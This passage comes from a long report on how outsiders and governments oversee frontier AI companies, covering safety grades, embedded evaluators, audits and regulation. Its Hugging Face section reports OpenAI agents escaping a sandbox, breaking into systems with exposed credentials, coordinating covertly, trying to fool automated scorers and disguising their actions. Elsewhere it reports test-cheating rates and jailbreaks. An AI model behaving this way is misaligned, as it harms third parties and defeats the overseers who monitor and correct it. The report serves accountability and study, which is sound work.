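| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ | C (C+) | B− |
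| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C | C− (C−) | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | C− | D+ (D) | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | D− | F (D) | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | D− | D− (D+) | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D | F (D) | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | F | F (D) | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | New | F | F (new) | D− |

The governance grade has less to do with boards than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's B is therefore not mainly a judgement on its trust, and OpenAI's C doesn't mean its safety committee is weak.

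An older edition looked at oversight more closely. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published percentages for "risk governance", the part of a safety framework that covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Some of the detailed results were:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 48% | 38% | 23% | 16% | 15% |
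| A named person responsible for each main risk | 25% | 10% | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oversight by a body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A culture in which staff can speak up | 90% | 1% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The 2026 edition has no direct equivalent of these percentages. Risk governance is one of four indicators behind its safety frameworks grade, and the reviewers did not score it separately. The closest results are that grade and the governance grade, so any comparison with the old percentages is rough.

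### What the scores can't show

Both indexes depend heavily on what companies publish. In July 2025, xAI scored 75% for naming the people responsible for its main risks, far above its competitors. A year later, reviewers found that its framework lacked any defined authority to make decisions. The framework or the standard may have changed, but a company can also earn points for a rule it rarely follows. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

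Chinese developers' low scores partly reflect a different system, in which they must satisfy regulators through security assessments and registrations that they may never publish. This only partly excuses them, because no binding national rule in China specifically requires them to assess catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Small changes in the safety index probably mean nothing. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary of 2.3. If five reviewers graded an area and one of them lowered OpenAI by a full letter, its overall score would fall by the same amount:

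1 ÷ 5 reviewers ÷ 6 areas ≈ 0.03

Between the editions, the institute also added one reviewer and two indicators on real-world harm and military use. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The weights are also judgements. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within an area, and the institute counts all six areas equally. The weighting of areas makes little difference at the top, because in every area Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. It matters more further down. xAI ranks below Zhipu and Alibaba mainly because of its F for current harms, which reflects reports that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of children. On the letter grades alone, xAI would rank above both if the index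 left that area out.

The people who produce the scores also have their own views and interests. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. According to the institute, one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that they had already finalised the scores. A reader who disagrees with the institute about superintelligence may reasonably give some indicators less weight, though none of this shows that the grades are wrong.

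Tests of how models behave can produce a very different ranking. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, even though Google DeepMind comes third in the safety index. Two other Google models did best at resisting instructions that attackers hid in a document or web page.

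Gray Swan has a conflict of interest too, because its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but OpenAI's first-place result would be easier to trust if someone without a role at OpenAI repeated the test.

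## Who outside the companies can check what they say?

Most outsiders who see inside a frontier AI company need its permission, and very few can make it act on what they find. Evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, now get the deepest access, but companies can still remove confidential evidence from the evaluators' reports. Journalists can publish without a company's consent but usually see much less.

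| Who checks | Who pays them | What they may see | Can they publish without consent? | Must anyone act on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR | Mostly donors | What the company agrees to show | Sometimes, with redactions | No |
| Commercial evaluators, such as Accenture | The company | What the company agrees to show | Depends on the contract | No |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | What the company agrees to show, and any model the public can download | Depends on the agreement | No |
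| Auditors under a legal mandate | Usually the company | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Employees | The company | What their jobs let them see | Rarely, if the information is confidential | No, but officials may investigate |
| Journalists | Readers, advertisers or donors | Leaks, interviews and public records | Yes | No |
| People who sue | Themselves or their lawyers | Documents that a court orders the company to hand over | Only what the court allows | Yes, if they win a court order |

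### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and told the public on 21 July.

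OpenAI invited two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. On 26 August it published its own 37-page report, and the outside investigators published 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators were Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

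| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Main subject | Security failures, the response and planned fixes | What the agents did, and why |
| Access | OpenAI's own systems and staff | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message board entries, and talks with nine researchers |
| Final say over the text | OpenAI | The investigators, except that OpenAI could redact non-public information |

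The outsiders mainly contributed a much fuller account of how the agents cooperated. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents knew that this was unethical and outside their task.

The outside investigators also described the models' motive less favorably than OpenAI did. OpenAI's introduction calls the break-in a by-product of the models "attempting to solve" the tests. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already thought their tasks were impossible, often correctly, and were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small experiment. OpenAI's report does discuss cheating on tests, as a general lesson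 for training.

Only OpenAI's report explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were misusing an internal system. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken over that system, made some fixes, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

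### What the investigators could not verify

The outsiders had agreed with OpenAI not to examine the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's word on how its managers handled the warnings, the part of the story most relevant to its board. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had proposed that a full investigation cover this and test whether the developer's fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months.

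Even within the agreed scope, the investigators depended on OpenAI for data. They could not search its systems or question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant message board activity.

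There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could publish. Their private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted in the text.

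METR and Redwood took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The agency doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, and it decides which questions to ask. It can't order an airline to change anything, so this model would solve only the problem of access.

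### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access, so in principle they could see warnings like those at OpenAI before an attack. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would host them too.

Anthropic's main arrangement so far is with the outside evaluator METR. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR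 may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic plans a middle level of access for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. METR is in a weaker position than those inspectors, because Anthropic chose it and nobody has to act on its findings. A bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and the regulator they work for can order it to change its practices.

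On 5 November METR published the first results on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

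That is a legitimate reason, and arguably a safety reason too, since faster competitors could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions mean readers can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement. METR's right to disclose that the redactions mattered is valuable because readers might otherwise have assumed the published evidence was complete.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

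| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Restrictions on what it can publish from conversations with staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
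| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

The embedded pilots at OpenAI are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

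Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

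OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The pilots could well produce useful findings, but if the assessors had been working on these terms in June, they would probably not have seen the on-call staff decide to let the test continue.

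### Google, Meta and xAI

As of early December 2026, Google, Meta and xAI were not known to have embedded any evaluators, although all three promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House accord in September.

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI let METR examine their internal use of AI in a pilot. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without its permission. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. xAI did not take part, though METR lists it among the companies that have provided access and free computing for METR's other work.

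### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, employ their own technical staff and don't depend on developers for money. Both test some models before release, but they need the developer's agreement and can't block a model. Their access to classified knowledge gives them an advantage over private evaluators on some national security risks. But they answer to governments that may want their domestic AI industry to succeed.

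Neither institute needs permission to test a model that anyone can download. For example, CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. A Chinese developer that publishes its models is therefore easier to check in one respect than OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it discloses little about its own tests. But testers who have only the finished model can't learn what happened during training or who approved the release.

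### Auditors and their clients

An auditor checks a company against a fixed standard, such as a law or the company's own safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 doesn't require any, although an earlier draft would have required them from 2030. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, but it allows exceptions, including for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

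Two California bills address who may audit or certify AI systems. AB 1405, as its sponsor wrote it in 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state before doing audits required by state law, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Registration would make auditors easier to identify but wouldn't show that they can judge a frontier model. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some legal protection if their products caused harm. That protection would give developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, which would encourage certifiers that need customers to be lenient.

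Financial auditing shows how serious this conflict of interest can become. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. The following year Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and created a body to inspect auditors.

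Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consulting firm as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a damaging report could hurt a product Accenture helps sell. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

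METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment. METR's *Updates* puts the funding commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 at about $71 million, so METR could lose a company's goodwill without running short of money, but it would also lose its access to that company. A law like Illinois's could reduce that pressure if it let auditors demand documents and stopped companies from dismissing auditors over an unfavourable finding. Auditors also need a demanding standard to check against, because a company can easily comply with its own safety framework if the framework is vague.

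### Protection for staff who report dangers

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does, but they risk their jobs and savings by speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision on equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and it released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

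The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks at AI developers. A developer may not stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and may not punish them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors of the reports every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

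These rules would help a safety researcher who finds a dangerous test result, but not a contractor who finds the same thing. They also don't cover disclosures to the press or to outside evaluators.

That last gap may already have mattered. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account.

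Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company has good reason to protect the details of unreleased models, even from evaluators it has invited. But embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so the dismissals could reduce what they learn even if OpenAI was justified.

### Staff letters, resignations and protests

Some employees skip official channels and try to persuade the public. In July 2026 AI company staff published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested.

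Amodei published his essay on embedded evaluators within days of Coxon's resignation and called it *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a title very close to that of the staff letter. The timing and title suggest that pressure from inside had some effect, though he may have been planning the commitment already. Letters and resignations are good evidence of what well-informed people fear, but weaker evidence about any particular model, because the writers usually can't publish the documents behind their concerns.

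Protesters have even less information, but they can draw attention to what is already public. In June 2025 the campaign group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office over the late safety report on Gemini 2.5. It then organised the British politicians' letter to Google about the same report. That September two men held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, unsuccessfully demanding a halt to the race to build more powerful AI.

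### What lawsuits can uncover

A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents and make its leaders answer questions under oath, as Musk's case against OpenAI did.

Other suits concern harm to users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their complaint quoted at length from his conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI denied responsibility, but it announced parental controls the week after the parents sued.

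In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove its claims. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could ask for the internal messages and decisions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. The public might have to wait years to see them, and a settlement could keep most of them private.

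## How do legislators and regulators reach these companies?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most capable models, and the company switched both off for everyone the same day. No other official action that year seems to have taken a frontier model off the market. Most officials could only ask for a briefing, hold a hearing or invite companies to sign a pledge, and the companies largely decided how far to cooperate.

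Congress has passed no law broadly regulating the development or use of AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but generally can't impose new duties on private companies without authorisation from Congress. To compel an AI developer to act, federal officials therefore have to rely on laws about other subjects, such as exports, consumer protection or government purchasing.

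| Channel | Legal basis | What officials can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | None needed | Nothing | The company chooses what to share |
| Public hearing | A legislature's power to investigate | Attendance, if it issues a summons | Witnesses can say they don't remember |
| Voluntary agreement | None needed | Nothing | Breaking it carries no set penalty |
| Demand for documents | A subpoena or a regulator's statute | Internal records | A company can make officials go to court |
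| Investigation | A law the company may have broken | Records and testimony | The conduct must fit an existing law |
| Fine or order | A statute | Payment, or an end to some activity | The company can challenge it in court |
| Government purchasing | Contract and procurement law | Nothing directly, but the company may lose sales | It works only on companies that want the business |

### Private briefings and early access to models

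Companies can brief officials without a law requiring it, and they can stop at any time. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump tried to make this contact more regular with Executive Order 14409. He asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before releasing them widely, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. He told the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to arrange this, according to the order's text in the Federal Register. They had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

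The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the approach as voluntary national security oversight without licensing or mandatory clearance. Officials who find something alarming during the 30 days can ask the developer to wait, but the order itself gives them no power to require it.

The government may not need a formal order to influence a launch. OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before its launch in late June. At the government's request, it delayed the full launch and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline,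 so it had good reason to think that refusing might bring an order.

### What a hearing can compel

The Supreme Court has long held that Congress's power to make laws includes the power to gather information for them, though the US Constitution doesn't mention congressional hearings. Witnesses usually come voluntarily. If they refuse, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Congress can hold someone who defies a subpoena in contempt, which is a crime, but normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute.

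A subpoena can't make a witness give useful answers. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress around the beginning of December 2026, he mostly said he did not know or recall things, according to reports cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Lying to Congress is a crime, but it's very hard to prove that someone remembers more than they admit. Committees get more from a hearing when they already have the relevant documents and can ask about a particular message or decision.

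OpenAI faced a hearing in Australia on 6 October over an agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia's federal parliament can summon witnesses and punish contempt, but it can fine a company at most A$25,000 and can't readily enforce a summons against executives in San Francisco. A company in OpenAI's position would therefore attend mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

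Australian law also leaves a gap before any hearing. Its privacy rules require organisations to report serious breaches of personal data they hold, but an organisation may not know that anyone got into its system. If a developer's AI agent gained access, the developer may be the only one who knows, and these rules don't generally require it to tell the system's owner.

### The White House accord

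On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, and it's unclear whether it declined or was not asked. No Chinese or French developer signed either.

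The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and ensures that problems get fixed.

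The outside auditor has the narrow job of assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as the company designed it. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

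Nobody can directly enforce the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

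The accord could still matter indirectly, through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. It might do the same if a signatory advertised an independent safety audit that never took place. The accord's vaguer promises, such as "robust" controls, would be much harder to enforce this way.

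The board committee is where the signatories differ most from one another. This is how the five AI developers among them compared in early December 2026, on what they had made public:

| Signatory | Board committee for AI safety | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | METR and Accenture, among others |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Four pilots |
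| Google | Alphabet's risk committee, whose published duties don't mention AI | None known to be embedded |
| Meta | None known; its privacy committee covers AI only where personal data is involved | None known to be embedded |
| xAI | None known on SpaceX's board | None known to be embedded |

The accord probably caused little of this, even at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had board committees and had pledged to host outside evaluators before they signed. The accord would be more useful if it led Meta or SpaceX to create a board committee. Zuckerberg called the commitments "a significant positive step", and Meta could easily set one up.

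### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The White House initially released nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

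Its role became somewhat clearer at its first official meeting on 15 October, when it adopted a charter that runs for 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on implementing the accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees as well:

- Michael leads one on reporting and response.
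- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.

The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

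Michael's committee may turn out to be the most important. It is supposed to develop a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That week its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

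The Force has little power to back up its warning, because Congress has not authorized it to fine companies or demand their records. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the Force can mainly refer cases to those agencies, which must then find a law the company has broken.

Computer crime law can be difficult to apply to these companies. In his June order, Trump told the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking offence requires someone to access a computer intentionally without permission. OpenAI could argue that no employee intended the break-in when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and prosecutors would need a different theory to charge the company.

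The Justice Department announced a "Super Intelligence" task force in early November to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI technology, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. This purpose mostly concerns AI developers as potential victims of crime, and does not cover what the department would do if a developer's own models caused harm.

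### Demands for documents and formal investigations

Officials learn more when they can demand a company's records. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. A senator can request documents by letter, but the company doesn't have to answer. Committees, and subcommittees with the necessary authority, can subpoena them. If a company defies a Senate subpoena, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce it, which may take months.

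The November elections will change who can use the subpoena power. By Novak's count, Democrats had won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, with some races still undecided. Hawley, a Republican, will be in the minority from January, so he will need Democratic support for any subpoena. Novak expects the new majorities to start investigations that could embarrass companies seen as complicit in Trump's actions. These investigations might produce many documents about the companies' dealings with the White House but few about the safety of their models.

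The FTC's investigation covers more of the industry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, which would mean the disclosure didn't prompt it.

The FTC has two main ways to get information. It can order companies to file special reports about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of anything, or it can demand documents and testimony in an investigation of possible wrongdoing. If a company refuses, the agency may have to go to court. The FTC's broadest power is over "unfair or deceptive" practices. That power is much better suited to a company that misleads customers about its safeguards than to one that takes reckless risks without deceiving anyone. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first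 deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order that restricts the company and seek penalties if the company violates it.

Ferguson's two roles make the investigation harder to judge. He chairs the agency that is investigating the developers and helps lead a task force that Trump created to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He could find it awkward to restrict a company the White House regards as a national asset, though the roles needn't conflict, since safer products could help American companies compete.

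The European Commission has clearer powers over AI because the EU passed a law, the AI Act, that grants them. The Commission starts by requesting information, and a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the Commission wants, and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that fails to comply or gives incorrect or misleading answers. For a large developer, the fine may reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. If the information isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

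A request for information from the European Commission is more serious than a letter from a US senator, even if the two contain the same questions. But the Commission could only begin enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so developers don't yet know how strict it will be.

### How Commerce took Claude Fable 5 offline

The order to Anthropic, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, came ten days after Trump set up his voluntary scheme. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm on 12 June, shortly after launching Claude Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5.

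| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic disables both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials to negotiate |
| 23 June | One of Anthropic's customers sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
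| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He didn't order the company to withdraw the models, but Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it shut everyone out.

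The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. According to the company, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

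Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so officials had already seen the model. Some of the pressure came from outside government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had told senior officials about researchers who had bypassed the safeguards. Those reports described a more serious bypass, which gave access to the model's ability to write working attack code.

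When Lutnick restored some partners' access on 26 June, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Four days later he said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This is the language of a licensing system, which Trump's order of 2 June had avoided creating. A developer that wanted to prevent a similar block would have little idea what standard its model had to meet.

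### Did Commerce have the authority?

Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services. Commerce can do this in a confidential letter, without the public process that normally comes before a new rule.

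The main legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. In Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

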